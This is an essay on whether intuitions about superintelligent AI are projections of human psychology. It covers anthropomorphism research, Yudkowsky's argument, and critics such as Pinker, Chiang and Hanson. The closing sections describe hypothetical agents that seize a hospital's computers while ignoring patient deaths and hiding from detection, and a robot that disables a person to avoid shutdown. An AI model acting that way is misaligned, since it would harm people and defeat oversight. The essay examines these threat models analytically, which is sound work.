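# Human psychology as a source of intuitions about superintelligent agents

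## How people predict other minds, and how they apply this to machines

A superintelligent agent is a system that pursues goals and far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Most people who think about such a system have some idea of how it would behave, and they often have it before they have heard any argument. Six expectations come up often:

- A smarter agent would be a kinder one.
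- Its goals would stay as they were at the start.
- Its goals would mature with experience, as a person's do.
- It would listen to reason if someone showed it that it was wrong.
- People could always switch it off.
- It would want to dominate.

Few people hold all six, and nobody could hold them all consistently, since goals that mature do not stay fixed. Many people who hold one hold it as an intuition, meaning that it seems true to them without their having inferred it from an argument. Philosophers also call this state a "seeming". An intuition can persist after a person stops believing it. The two lines in the Müller-Lyer drawing still look unequal to someone who knows they are equal, and a very intelligent machine may still seem wise to someone who has concluded that it need not be. How much an intuition counts as evidence may depend on where it came from. In what philosophers call a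 "debunking argument", someone argues that a belief or intuition loses its support once people learn how it came about.

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues as a means. A chess program's final goal is checkmate. Winning the opponent's queen is an instrumental goal, and a good program will give up its own queen if that leads to mate. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means, such as resources and continued operation. Both claims leave out emotions and character, which is unusual because people rely heavily on these to predict what someone will do.

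### Theory and simulation

Philosophers use the term folk psychology for the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by beliefs, desires, emotions and character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of Steve, who leaves his house. An observer who thinks that Steve wants a banana, and that he believes there are none at home but some at the grocery store, can explain why he left, predict where he is going and meet him there. People do this many times a day, but how they do it is disputed.

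According to the theory-theory, people predict behaviour using a tacit theory of how beliefs, desires and actions are related. For example, they know that people who want something and believe the shop has it tend to go there, so if Steve wants a banana and believes the shop has some, they infer that he is probably on his way. Simulation theory, which Robert Gordon and Jane Heal put forward in its modern form in 1986, requires much less stored information. On this account, a chess player predicts her opponent's next move by imagining that she has the opponent's aims and beliefs, deciding what to do, and attributing that decision to the opponent. Some researchers accept both accounts. *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review of work on children and voice assistants, treats simulation and knowledge-based inference as different routes that human social thinking can take.

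Prediction by theory and prediction by simulation are likely to go wrong in different ways when the other mind is a machine. Someone who predicts by theory makes a mistake when a generalisation that holds for people fails for the machine, and she can correct it by learning a better generalisation. Someone who predicts by simulation can only use her own mind. She can imagine having different beliefs and aims, but a human mechanism still turns them into a decision, and it includes any boredom, pity or pride she forgets to exclude. Suppose she asks what a machine would do on learning that its operators mean to replace it. If she would dread being replaced, she will predict resistance, while a more placid person may predict acceptance, though neither has used any information about the machine.

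### Predicting from goals alone

People can predict behaviour from beliefs and desires without assuming most other features of human psychology. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) illustrates this with a person playing chess against a computer. From the physical stance, the player would predict the computer's next move from its physical state and the laws of nature, which would work in principle but take far too long. From the design stance, she would follow the program step by step and assume that the machine runs as its designers intended. But the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. That left the intentional stance, in which the player assumes the computer has certain goals and information, works out the most rational move given both, and expects that move.

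Dennett thought it made no difference to the calculation whether the computer "really" has beliefs. His later summary, *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), extends the idea to any system that people can predict by this method, "whatever its innards". He imagined travellers who find moving, multiplying things on a distant planet. However unlike people these things were, the travellers could still ascribe beliefs and desires to them. Dennett called this "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing" because it carries over only the categories of rationality, perception and action, and does not assume that the creatures share any human hopes, pleasures or foibles.

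The intentional stance is more modest than imagining oneself in the machine's place, but it needs goals as an input. In chess the rules provide them. In Dennett's example of a distant planet, natural selection does, since evolved creatures will mostly want what helps them survive and reproduce. Neither is guaranteed to supply the goals of a superintelligent agent, so whoever wants to predict it has to find them out from how its developers made it or from what it does. At this point it is easy to assume human goals without noticing. Dennett also saw that the method weakens when the predictor is a poorer reasoner than the system. A weak chess player can be confident that a much stronger program will beat her and still have no idea which move it will make.

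### Shapes, gods and a computer called Uncomp

People also apply folk psychology to things that have no minds. In the classic demonstration, *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) twice showed 34 undergraduate women a film of roughly two and a half minutes and asked them to write down what happened. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move about, and in and out of a rectangle with a section that opens like a door. One woman described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though even she slipped into calling the large triangle "he". The other 33 described living beings, nearly always people (two described birds), and 19 of them told a connected story.

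A second group of 36 women were told to treat the shapes as persons, so their answers are evidence of how much viewers agreed, but not that the habit is spontaneous. All but one described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered, domineering or something similar, and half of the group interpreted the fight between the triangles as two men fighting over a woman. A third group of 44 saw the film backwards. All but two still reported human actions, though the questions encouraged such answers, and their stories varied far more.

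None of these women can have believed that a piece of cardboard was angry. Heider and Simmel had also arranged the movements almost as a short drama, and they used words like "fight" and "chases" in their own summary because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated to follow. Describing the shapes this way is partly sensible, since "the big one chases the small one" summarizes many positions and speeds in a few words, much as talk of goals does for Dennett's chess player.

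People also vary in how much they do this. In *On Seeing Human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed a theory of when people anthropomorphize, or expect human traits in something that is not human. They named three factors. The first is how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and how well it seems to fit the thing in question. The other two are motives, namely the wish to understand and explain what the thing does (effectance motivation) and the wish for social contact. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* applies the theory to robots and lists a human-like body, a voice and gestures among the cues that bring knowledge about humans to mind. It also links effectance motivation to anxiety about an uncertain agent and to the importance of predicting it. If the theory is right, superintelligent agents are close to a worst case for anthropomorphism, because nobody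 has experience of them to draw on instead of experience of people, and predicting them correctly may matter a great deal.

The closest experiment to the case of a superintelligent machine is in *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity* (Barrett and Keil, 1996), which was mostly about God. Students first filled in a questionnaire that asked them to assume God exists. In it, 94.4% agreed that God knows everything, and the same share agreed that God can do several mental activities at once. None said that God is in one place at a time. The students also listened to eight stories of about 100 words each. In one, a boy trapped in a river prays while God is answering another prayer in another part of the world, and "before long" God pushes away the rock that holds the boy's leg. After each story, the students had about two seconds per item to mark whether the story had included it. Some items were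 plain facts, such as whether the boy was swimming alone. Others attributed a human limitation to God, for example that God had just finished answering another prayer when God helped the boy. No story said this kind of thing, so the right answer to these items was always "no". The students got 86.2% of the factual items right and 38.8% of the items about God.

Another 15 students heard the same stories with God replaced by "Uncomp", a supercomputer that the United Nations had built to keep the peace. The experimenter told them that Uncomp has sensors on every square centimetre of the earth, has no central processor, does not move and performs many functions in many places at the same time. In a seven-question quiz, 14 of the 15 made no mistakes and the other made one. They then scored 49.1% on the items about Uncomp, against 81.5% on the factual ones. Some remembered Uncomp as moving, minutes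 after correctly answering that it cannot.

In a follow-up, 81 students could consult the printed stories and take as much time as they liked. One group read about Mog, Beebo and Swek, three invented beings with no limits on attention, and could look back at the descriptions of these beings. To compare groups, Barrett and Keil divided each student's accuracy on the items about the agent by their accuracy on the factual items. A low ratio means that students often attributed human limits to the agent.

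| Agent in the stories | Conditions | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| God | Heard the stories, answered from memory | 45.1% |
| Uncomp | Heard the stories, answered from memory | 59.9% |
| Superman | Text in view | 46.1% |
| God, with the instruction to think of God as "radically different from a human" | Text in view | 55.9% |
| God | Text in view | 62.2% |
| God, after rating a list of God's powers | Text in view | 76.6% |
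| Mog, Beebo and Swek | Text and descriptions in view | 92.5% |

Finally, 13 new students rewrote four of the God stories in their own words. Half of the 52 versions contained human limitations that the originals did not, such as "The noise was so loud God couldn't hear the birds". Only two contained additions that stressed how unlike a human God is. The students added the human limitations without being prompted by leading items.

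Nobody retold the Uncomp stories, however, and readers have sometimes drawn stronger conclusions from Uncomp than the data support. In a draft chapter on the risks of AI, Yudkowsky (2006) called it a "superintelligent computer" and took the key result to be that people picture an AI in human terms even when they consciously believe it is unlike a human. But the description the students heard gives Uncomp vast senses and reach, with no exceptional powers of reasoning. A score of 49.1% on yes-or-no items is also about what 15 people would get by tossing coins, so confusion about a strange new thing would explain it nearly as well as a human picture of Uncomp would. The human traits tested were being in one place, attending to one thing at a time and needing to see or hear. The students were not asked whether Uncomp was kind, ambitious or open to persuasion, and the description had already given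 it separate programs for ethics and emotions. The experiment supports the general point that people can know one thing about an agent and imagine another, but it does not bear directly on any of the six intuitions.

Westh (2011), in *Anthropomorphism in god concepts*, argued that the wording of the stories prompted many of the human-like readings of God. For example, saying that "though" God was busy elsewhere, God responded "before long" implies that being busy elsewhere is an obstacle. On this view the students were following cues in the narrative, and the good results for Mog, Beebo and Swek came from descriptions that gave strong cues against a human-like reading. Westh proposed rerunning the experiment without such wording, and expected human-like readings to become rarer but not disappear. That seems a fair criticism of the numbers, but it is less reassuring than it looks, since people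 mostly encounter future machines in stories too. The wider finding also doesn't depend on these eight texts. Heiphetz, Lane and colleagues (2016) reviewed research from several branches of psychology and from neuroscience, and concluded that adults explicitly distinguish God's mind from human minds but do so far less in their implicit responses.

### A rule of thumb that has to be tested

Dacey (2017), writing about the study of animals in *Anthropomorphism as Cognitive Bias*, treats anthropomorphism as a heuristic, or quick rule of thumb, rather than simply a mistake. People unconsciously use folk psychology to interpret an animal's behaviour as they would a person's. Like other heuristics, this often, but not always, leads to error, and nobody can know when it fails without testing it.

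Dacey's main example is a 1961 photograph of Ham, a chimpanzee on his way to the capsule that would carry him into space. Ham seems to be beaming with excitement or pride. But in chimpanzees this expression is a "fear grin", and fear is the more likely reaction to being strapped into a seat and taken to a strange enclosure. Fear takes no less intelligence than happiness, so a viewer who thinks Ham is happy has misread his emotion but has not overrated his mind. Dacey uses the case to argue against Morgan's Canon, the rule that researchers should prefer the simplest psychological process that can predict the behaviour. The Canon corrects for overrating animals, which is only one of the errors people make and may not be the main one. A similar blanket rule for AI, "assume it is less human than it looks", would have the same defect. It could also lead people into mechanomorphism, the expectation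 that an AI will behave like a stereotypical machine, rigid and unthinking.

Knowing about the bias does not remove it either. Ham still looks happy to people who have read about the fear grin. Dacey draws on research into racial bias in which experimenters briefly showed people a black or a white face and then asked them to identify an object as a tool or a weapon. Participants told to avoid using race made more racially biased errors than participants given no such instruction. In another experiment, resolving to think the word "safe" when seeing a black face reduced the bias, while resolving to think "accurate" did not. Dacey concludes that demands for accuracy do little to reduce bias and that specific contrary information, present at the right moment, helps more. He suggests that researchers use checklists of alternative explanations and known errors, but says this suggestion needs testing.

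Extending findings about racial bias to animals relies on analogy, and extending them to machines relies on a more distant one, but Barrett and Keil's results fit it rather well. Telling students to think of God as radically different from a human did not help them, whereas giving them a page describing what Mog, Beebo and Swek can do removed nearly all the errors. Writing such a page requires knowledge of the agent. Primatologists can learn what a fear grin means by watching chimpanzees in frightening and pleasant situations, and researchers can study existing AI systems in a comparable way. Nobody can yet do this with a superintelligent agent, so for now people have to check their intuitions about one against weaker systems and against argument.

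## The case that these intuitions are projections of human psychology

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks that people use their own minds as a model for every other mind, and that intuitions formed this way are no evidence about how a superintelligent agent would behave. He compared human and machine psychology in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). His main statement of the argument is the chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He and his colleague Nate Soares returned to the subject in 2025, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize the book but think it comes closer than any other text to a canonical case for AI doom.

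### From ancestral rivals to the space of minds

Yudkowsky's 2008 argument starts from sexual reproduction. Suppose an adaptation needs ten genes, each present in a random half of the population. Then only one organism in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, has all ten. A gene that is useful only alongside the other nine gives almost no advantage until those nine are common, so complex machinery can evolve only if nearly the whole species comes to share it. Robins may differ in how smooth their feathers are, for example, but they all have wings. Yudkowsky applies this to the brain, citing research that found joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise in every known culture, with the same facial expressions. People overlook how alike they are because they take shared traits for granted, as when anthropologists find it unremarkable that a newly discovered tribe tells stories.

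Every powerful intelligence our ancestors met was another human. They could predict a rival by imagining what they would do in the rival's place, and this usually worked because both brains had the same design. This account is close to the simulation theory of Gordon and Heal, with an evolutionary explanation of why simulation works. Yudkowsky adds, citing Barrett and Keil, that the habit is unconscious. Merely hearing something called an "intelligence" is enough to give people expectations about what it wants. That may be worse than having no expectations, since people without any would know to look for an answer.

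The next step in the argument is that human minds are a tiny fraction of the minds that could exist. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine a map of every possible mind, with all humans in a tiny circle in one corner, inside a slightly larger circle for all biological life. "Artificial intelligence" refers to nearly all of the map. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, a later restatement, argues that if designing a mind involves at least a billion yes-or-no choices, there are at least 2^1,000,000,000 possible designs, and the answers to most questions about what "AIs" do depend on the design. Yudkowsky suggests that two AIs might have less in common than a person and a petunia, which at least share some molecular machinery. This comparison is a little misleading, because shared enzymes are not evidence of whether two minds are alike.

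Yudkowsky concludes that asking one's own brain is not a legitimate way to predict an arbitrary mind, but he does not conclude that nobody can predict an AI. No general method can work out what an arbitrary program will do, yet engineers build chips that multiply correctly because they choose designs they understand. Similarly, a civil engineer only has to design one bridge that will carry a 30-ton lorry, not work out which of all possible structures would. In 2008, Yudkowsky feared that AI researchers would instead keep adding algorithms that worked, without understanding the whole, and still feel sure that the result was friendly. He thinks that not knowing how to make an AI friendly is much less dangerous if the researchers know that they don't know.

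Human psychology also affects how much power people expect intelligence to bring. Yudkowsky thinks people picture Einstein when they hear the word "intelligence", because they are used to comparing humans with one another. This makes it seem sensible to say that intelligence is no match for a gun, even though human intelligence produced guns. The whole range from the village idiot to Einstein is tiny beside the range from an amoeba to a human. Someone who expects to switch off a superintelligent agent may be imagining a scholar who is good at mathematics and bad at politics.

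### The alien on the magazine cover

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration comes from pulp science fiction, whose covers sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. A giant insect with a separate evolutionary history has no reason to desire women. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky supposes that the artist never considered the insect's mind, but found the woman sexy, treated this as a fact about her, like her height, and so saw nothing odd in the monster's interest. He calls this the mind projection fallacy, the physicist E. T. Jaynes's term for mistaking a state of one's own mind for a property of an object. For example, someone who calls a phenomenon "mysterious" seems to be describing the phenomenon but is describing his own ignorance. People can easily make the same mistake about goals. Someone who finds it pointless to count grains of sand may assume that any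 intelligent agent would see that it is pointless.

The 2025 supplement, *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, explains the same covers differently. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the artists did put themselves in the monster's place and still found the woman attractive. An artist who forgot the monster's mind can correct the error by asking what the monster would want, but one who already asked, and answered from his own desires, needs to know something about giant insects. Neither account rests on evidence about real illustrators, who were painting for human buyers and may have had no view about insects. The covers therefore illustrate the mistake well but are poor evidence that people make it.

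The draft on Yudkowsky's own website (2007) includes a passage that the published chapter leaves out. In it, someone objects that a male bug would surely prefer female bugs. The illustrator replies that the alien may start out liking hard exoskeletons, but once it meets human women it will realise that their skin is softer and nicer, and it will use advanced technology to re-engineer itself to like soft skin. Yudkowsky calls this a "fallacy-at-one-remove". The illustrator reaches the same conclusion as before by assuming that the alien has a human opinion about which tastes are worth having, but an alien that likes exoskeletons has no reason to want to stop liking them.

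Some hopeful arguments about AI follow the same pattern. Someone might grant that a superintelligent agent could start with a strange goal, but argue that it would be clever enough to notice that the goal is strange and replace it. "Strange" means strange to people, and the argument gives no reason why the agent should mind. Yudkowsky warns that a long chain of reasoning does not protect against projection, because each extra step is another place where a human assumption can be made unnoticed. He also thinks that if projection produced the conclusion, arguments found afterwards do not change the cause of the belief. This is a fair description of how someone came to believe something, but an argument found for bad reasons may still be sound, so each has to be checked for the hidden assumption.

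### Foxes, rabbits and flour beetles

Yudkowsky recommends studying evolutionary biology, preferably with the mathematics, as practice against anthropomorphism, because biologists once made this mistake about natural selection. Before 1966, several of them, including Vero Wynne-Edwards, Warder Allee and J. L. Brereton, believed that predators limit their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. Selection between individuals would not produce such restraint, since a fox that limits its breeding leaves fewer cubs than one that does not. The biologists therefore appealed to selection between groups. If foxes live in mostly separate groups, a group that limits its breeding is less likely to starve and can send colonists to places where groups that overbred have died out.

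The difficulty, as Yudkowsky explains in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, is that the rabbits a restrained fox leaves alone do not go only to restrained foxes. Her greedy neighbours' more numerous cubs eat them too. Restraint can spread only if

C/B < F_ST

where C is what restraint costs the fox that practises it, B is the benefit to the others, and F_ST measures how closely related the foxes who benefit are to her, on average. This is possible but demanding. Yudkowsky cites a simulation in which altruism costs 3% of fitness, purely altruistic groups are twice as fit as purely selfish ones, each group has 25 members, and migrants from other groups replace a fifth of the animals that die. Under these conditions both types survive. If the groups have 50 members instead, or if altruism costs 6%, selfishness takes over completely.

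About a decade after the controversy, the biologist Michael Wade created the necessary conditions in a laboratory. He bred groups of flour beetles and repeatedly selected some for large populations and others for small ones. After nine rounds, the groups selected for large populations averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small populations averaged 20, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, a later paper on group selection. Selection between groups had worked, but the adults in the small groups had evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female ones, rather than to breed with restraint.

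Yudkowsky (2008), in *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, tries to explain why the earlier biologists had not thought of this. He describes the brain as a search process that produces only solutions its owner would rank highly. People whose tribe is running short of food might propose one child per couple. They would not consider having as many children as possible and eating the neighbours' daughters, and they would not notice the omission. But an option's rank depends on the criterion used, and natural selection's criterion is which genes become more common. In Yudkowsky's view, the biologists began with a picture of nature in harmony and then looked for a mechanism that would produce it. He suspects that if someone had told them that evolution does not think like a person, they would have kept the conclusion and found a new reason for it.

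It is hard to say how far this is true of Wynne-Edwards and the others, because Yudkowsky infers their motives from the shape of their theory and does not quote them on how they came to it. A reader of *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* suggested that the theory had a more innocent origin in the fact that lions and elephants have few young at a time. Yudkowsky's answer to this kind of objection is that individual selection can favour four large eggs over eight small ones if more of the young survive that way, which involves no sacrifice for the group. This is a good answer about the biology, but it doesn't show what the biologists had in mind. Another reader pointed out that humans short of resources have often enslaved their neighbours and stopped them having children, so Yudkowsky had himself been too optimistic about people. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant what would occur to his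 readers and to the biologists, and that anthropomorphism is often the projection of rich-world habits. If so, people may project onto machines only what seems decent to people like themselves, which is narrower than human nature.

The precedent is also a single case, chosen because the prediction failed, and projecting human preferences onto natural selection is much less likely to work than projecting them onto an AI. Natural selection has no mind and cannot understand what people want, while a superintelligent agent would understand this very well. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, but worry that it would not care. The beetles show how badly an intuitive prediction can fail when the process behind the outcome is not guided by the predictor's preferences, but not whether a particular AI would share those preferences.

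### Kasparov and the "mere machine"

In their 2025 supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reject both anthropomorphism and mechanomorphism, even when the conclusion would support their case. They dismiss the idea that AIs will take revenge for unpaid work, because it assumes human resentment. They also dismiss the idea that an AI will blindly carry on with its task until everyone is dead, never realising that people wanted something else. This treats the AI like a runaway lawnmower, when an AI good at predicting the world would know what its operators meant. The film *The Matrix* combines the two errors. Its machines fit the stereotype of being cold and logical, and are therefore disgusted by human emotion, even though disgust is an emotion.

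Their main example is Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. In 1989 an interviewer asked him whether a computer would ever take the title. He called the idea ridiculous and said no machine would ever beat him, because no program would match human intelligence, in which he included intuition and imagination. In February 1996 he played an early version of IBM's Deep Blue. In the first game it gave up a pawn for a long-term advantage, which Kasparov had thought no computer could do. He called it "a wonderful and extremely human move". He lost that game but won the match, and thought he had done so largely by giving the machine nothing concrete to calculate towards. He decided that its intelligence was weird and inflexible and that he would therefore remain the stronger player for a few more years, but he lost a match to Deep Blue in 1997.

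Deep Blue searched enormous numbers of positions and judged each by a fairly simple formula, without the kind of intuition Kasparov meant. But the moves people call inspired are mostly moves that win, and a machine that searches far enough will find them too. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that Kasparov pictured a chess computer as a human player without imagination, and expected it to have such a player's weaknesses. They compare this to expecting a robot arm to fail because it has no blood. On this account, mechanomorphism is an indirect form of anthropomorphism, since in both cases people assume that a mind must work like a human one to work at all.

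A simpler explanation fits Kasparov nearly as well. He may have generalised from weak machines to future ones, because none of the many chess computers he had played had shown him anything like that pawn sacrifice. Yudkowsky and Soares speculate that the deeper cause is an evolved division between animals and objects. They mention that some patients with brain damage can no longer recognise animals but still recognise other things, while others have the reverse problem. Those cases are evidence about how people recognise things, which is only distantly related to how a chess champion forecasts what machines will do. Kasparov was also partly right, since today's best chess programs combine search with neural networks that judge a position without looking ahead, and the programs play worse if the networks are removed.

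The 2025 version corrects the original argument by recognizing that not every intuition about superintelligence looks like a projection of human character. People who expect an agent to keep the goals it was programmed with, or to let someone switch it off, may be thinking of it as an appliance. Telling them that the machine is not human will only make them more confident in these expectations.

### Possible minds and the minds people will build

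The argument is weakest where it moves from the size of the space of possible minds to predictions about real systems, because developers do not pick minds at random from that space. In *Counting arguments and AI*, segyges compares this kind of reasoning with the No Free Lunch theorems, which prove that any two optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Engineers still use optimisation successfully because the problems people want to solve resemble one another and are not a random sample. Similarly, most possible minds might be wholly indifferent to people while most of the minds that anyone builds are not.

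Quintin Pope makes a more direct objection in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. He expects the AI systems that people actually build to occupy only a small part of the space of possible minds, as humans do, and thinks they differ mainly in their training data. If so, it is irrelevant that two possible AIs could have less in common than a person and a petunia. But AI systems could all resemble one another and still be very unlike people. How humanlike they are depends on how developers train them, including how much effect training on human writing has.

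Yudkowsky's argument is stronger if it rests less on the size of the map. Let K be the statement that a certain agent is kind, and Q the fact that someone who imagines being the agent expects it to be kind. Imagining being the agent takes in no information about how the agent works. So unless something makes the agent's mind resemble the human one, the two are independent, and

P(K | Q) = P(K)

Imagining being a superintelligent agent gives people no evidence about whether it will be kind. Imagining being a stranger does give them some evidence about how he will behave, even if they know nothing about him, because common ancestry has given him a similar brain. Anyone who expects a machine to resemble humans in this way has to give a reason. The vast space of possible minds shows only that a machine need not resemble them.

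In this form, the argument shows that projection is unreliable, but its conclusions could still be true. P(K) might be high or low, and someone who gives up the intuition that the agent would be kind has not learned that it would be cruel or indifferent. Yudkowsky and Soares go further. They think an AI is much more likely to be indifferent to humanity, and to kill people as a side effect of pursuing its own ends. That is a claim about what training will produce, so the size of mind space cannot support it. They acknowledge this, and tell readers to look at how developers make these systems and how the systems behave.

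## The case that the fear of superintelligence is itself a projection

Like Yudkowsky, the psychologist Steven Pinker thinks people read human motives into machines, but he applies this to people who fear a takeover. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), Pinker writes that AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". The science fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks technologists who fear superintelligence are picturing their own companies, and the economist Robin Hanson attributes the fear to an ordinary suspicion of strangers and of change. If any of them is right, the intuition that a superintelligent agent would want to dominate may be no better founded than the intuition that it would be kind.

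### Dominant males

Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal. The goal has to come from somewhere else, which is essentially the orthogonality thesis. In humans it came from natural selection, a competitive process, so human reasoning comes with a wish to beat rivals and amass resources. His Popular Science article *We're told to fear robots*, adapted from a 2018 book, compares the fear of AI to a worry that jet planes, having surpassed eagles at flying, will one day swoop down and seize cattle. A designed mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos of an American comic strip, who use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for hungry humans.

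The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue similarly in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people confuse intelligence with the drive for dominance because our ancestors were often violent primates, and intelligence helped them gain rank and have offspring. But intelligence does not create that drive, any more than horns do. Female Asian elephants are very intelligent and live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun infer that dominance goes with testosterone more than with intelligence, and suggest that if people had descended from elephants, they might associate intelligence with cooperation. On this view, AI systems have no survival instinct unless someone gives them one, because they did not evolve.

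The animals are good evidence that a creature can be clever without wanting to rule. The argument's last step is weaker. Alexander Turner, who has worked on theorems about power-seeking, points out in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* that "evolution produces a survival instinct" does not imply "without evolution there is no survival instinct", since something else could produce one. The harm people fear also doesn't have to come from a drive to dominate. Humans have wiped out many species by clearing land for farms, usually without any wish to subdue the animals that lived there.

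### Ruthless companies

Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, starts with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is given the task of picking strawberries and keeps improving itself until it destroys civilisation and covers the earth with strawberry fields. Chiang argues that technology companies are the ones who really pursue a goal this single-mindedly. They try to grow exponentially, destroy their competitors and treat the damage as someone else's problem. He had found it odd that these imaginary AIs could solve any problem yet never stepped back, as most adults have, to ask whether their course of action was a good idea. He calls this ability "insight" and thinks corporations lack it, even though the people who run them have it. He concludes that technologists have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

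The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that anyone can construct such a story about anything. The same reasoning would dismiss black holes as a projection by star physicists, who draw money away from the humanities and so imagine stars that suck in everything around them, but black holes exist. He is reluctant to diagnose projection even in his own patients. When a woman says her husband hates their children, an amateur therapist may decide that she is the one who hates them, and then learn that the husband has been abusing them. Alexander also disputes the history, because the theory came from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and from Yudkowsky before technology billionaires took it up.

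Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was writing about capitalism and using AI only to illustrate it. That is true of most of the essay, but Chiang also says that the fears do not reflect a real threat, and the resemblance to corporations cannot establish that. If anything, the resemblance counts against him, because a corporation can pursue profit even when its staff understand the harm it does, so an organisation's knowledge of what people value need not govern its behaviour. Chiang's appeal to insight is also incomplete, because a strawberry-picking AI would need a standard of goodness to judge its plan, and if its only standard is picking strawberries, it will approve of the plan. Expecting otherwise repeats the mistake of Yudkowsky's illustrator, who assumed that an alien would discover that human skin is nicer.

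### Strangers and descendants

In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson explains the fear as "othering", the habit of marking out a group as dangerously different and closing ranks against it, rather than as a product of anyone's personality. He attributes it partly to prejudice against "a metal mind" and partly to a fear of change, which grows because nobody knows what future AIs will be like. Quillette's *Irrational AI nxiety* (2017) traces the fear to an evolved distrust of outsiders who might be hostile. It compares the fear to that of visitors whose palms sweat on the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon, although they are quite safe. The comparison works only if we already know that AI is safe too.

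In *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, Hanson notes that human cultures have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years, roughly in step with technology and the economy. He expects this change to become more than fifty times faster within a century or so. People alive today may then share the world with descendants who are more powerful than they are and have quite different values. He thinks anyone who dreads AIs with strange values but accepts such descendants is favouring flesh over metal. When he put this to his readers, most answered that humans would still share far more of what they value, but in his view they could hardly explain why.

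The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out the structure of this criticism in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*. The critics argue that people fear AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone or to create a worthless future, that neither belief is true, and that the extra fear is therefore mere partiality. Carlsmith observes that the argument depends on the claim that neither belief is true. Hanson's psychological diagnosis follows only once someone has shown that AIs are no more dangerous than descendants, and by then the diagnosis adds little. Hanson's readers struggled to say why AIs should be feared more than descendants, but Yudkowsky at least has an answer, which is that descendants would inherit a human brain.

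*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,702 people, who read about an AI described as autonomous (able to govern itself), as sentient (able to feel), as both or as neither. Describing the AI as sentient did more to make people attribute a mind to it and care about its treatment, while describing it as autonomous did more to make it seem a threat. This fits rather badly with the idea that people fear AI because they imagine it full of human passions, since the sentient AI should then have frightened them more. But a creature that can suffer also attracts sympathy, which may have offset the fear. And autonomy would worry both someone who distrusts outsiders and someone who has thought carefully about what an independent agent might do, so we can't tell from this result which of these explains the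 fear.

### Digits of pi

The main reply to all these writers is that the prediction of power-seeking comes from the argument for instrumental convergence, developed by Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012), and not from imagining a human in the machine. An agent prefers actions that make its final goal more likely, so it has a reason to seek whatever helps with almost any goal. This includes resources, continued operation, information, better reasoning and keeping the goal itself unchanged. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, suggests that most of these are forms of power, meaning the ability to achieve one's goals.

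*Institutional AI* (2026) uses the example of an agent that only wants to calculate digits of pi. Suppose it has a year and one computer, which produces one batch of digits a day. If it starts at once, it finishes with 365 batches. If it first spends 65 days acquiring nine more computers, it has ten machines for 300 days and finishes with 3,000. More generally, with T days in all, t days spent on acquisition and k machines afterwards, acquisition pays whenever

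k(T − t) > T

For ten machines and a year, that holds as long as acquisition takes no more than 328 days. The agent does not enjoy owning computers and has no rival to outdo. The result would be the same if its goal were to forecast the weather or design bridges, provided extra machines helped as much.

Now suppose the quickest way to get nine computers is to take over the ones that run a hospital. The patients' deaths would not change the number of digits the agent calculates, so it ignores them. It does consider the risk of getting caught, because it can't calculate digits if it loses its machines, and if the risk is high enough it will buy computers instead. Its behavior also depends on its goal, since an agent that wants only the first thousand digits will soon have them and has no use for a second machine.

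For the pi agent, amassing resources is simply good planning, whereas Pinker lists it alongside dominating rivals as a product of natural selection. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he calls scenarios of this kind self-refuting because they require engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe untested, and an AI that can rearrange matter but blunders over what its makers meant. The point about the engineers is a serious one. The point about the AI doesn't apply to the pi agent, which may understand exactly what its makers meant without wanting it, a distinction Pinker himself draws.

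*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a public exchange in which Zador and LeCun debated the argument with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell described a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee and can disable a person who might switch it off. Its best policy is to disable the person, with "no hatred, no desire for power, no built-in emotions". LeCun answered that nobody would be stupid enough to leave out safeguards, just as carmakers don't leave out brakes. Russell replied that developers already give systems the wrong objective, as when social media companies maximised clicks. By this stage they were arguing about whether engineers can specify goals well enough, and no longer about the psychology of dominant males.

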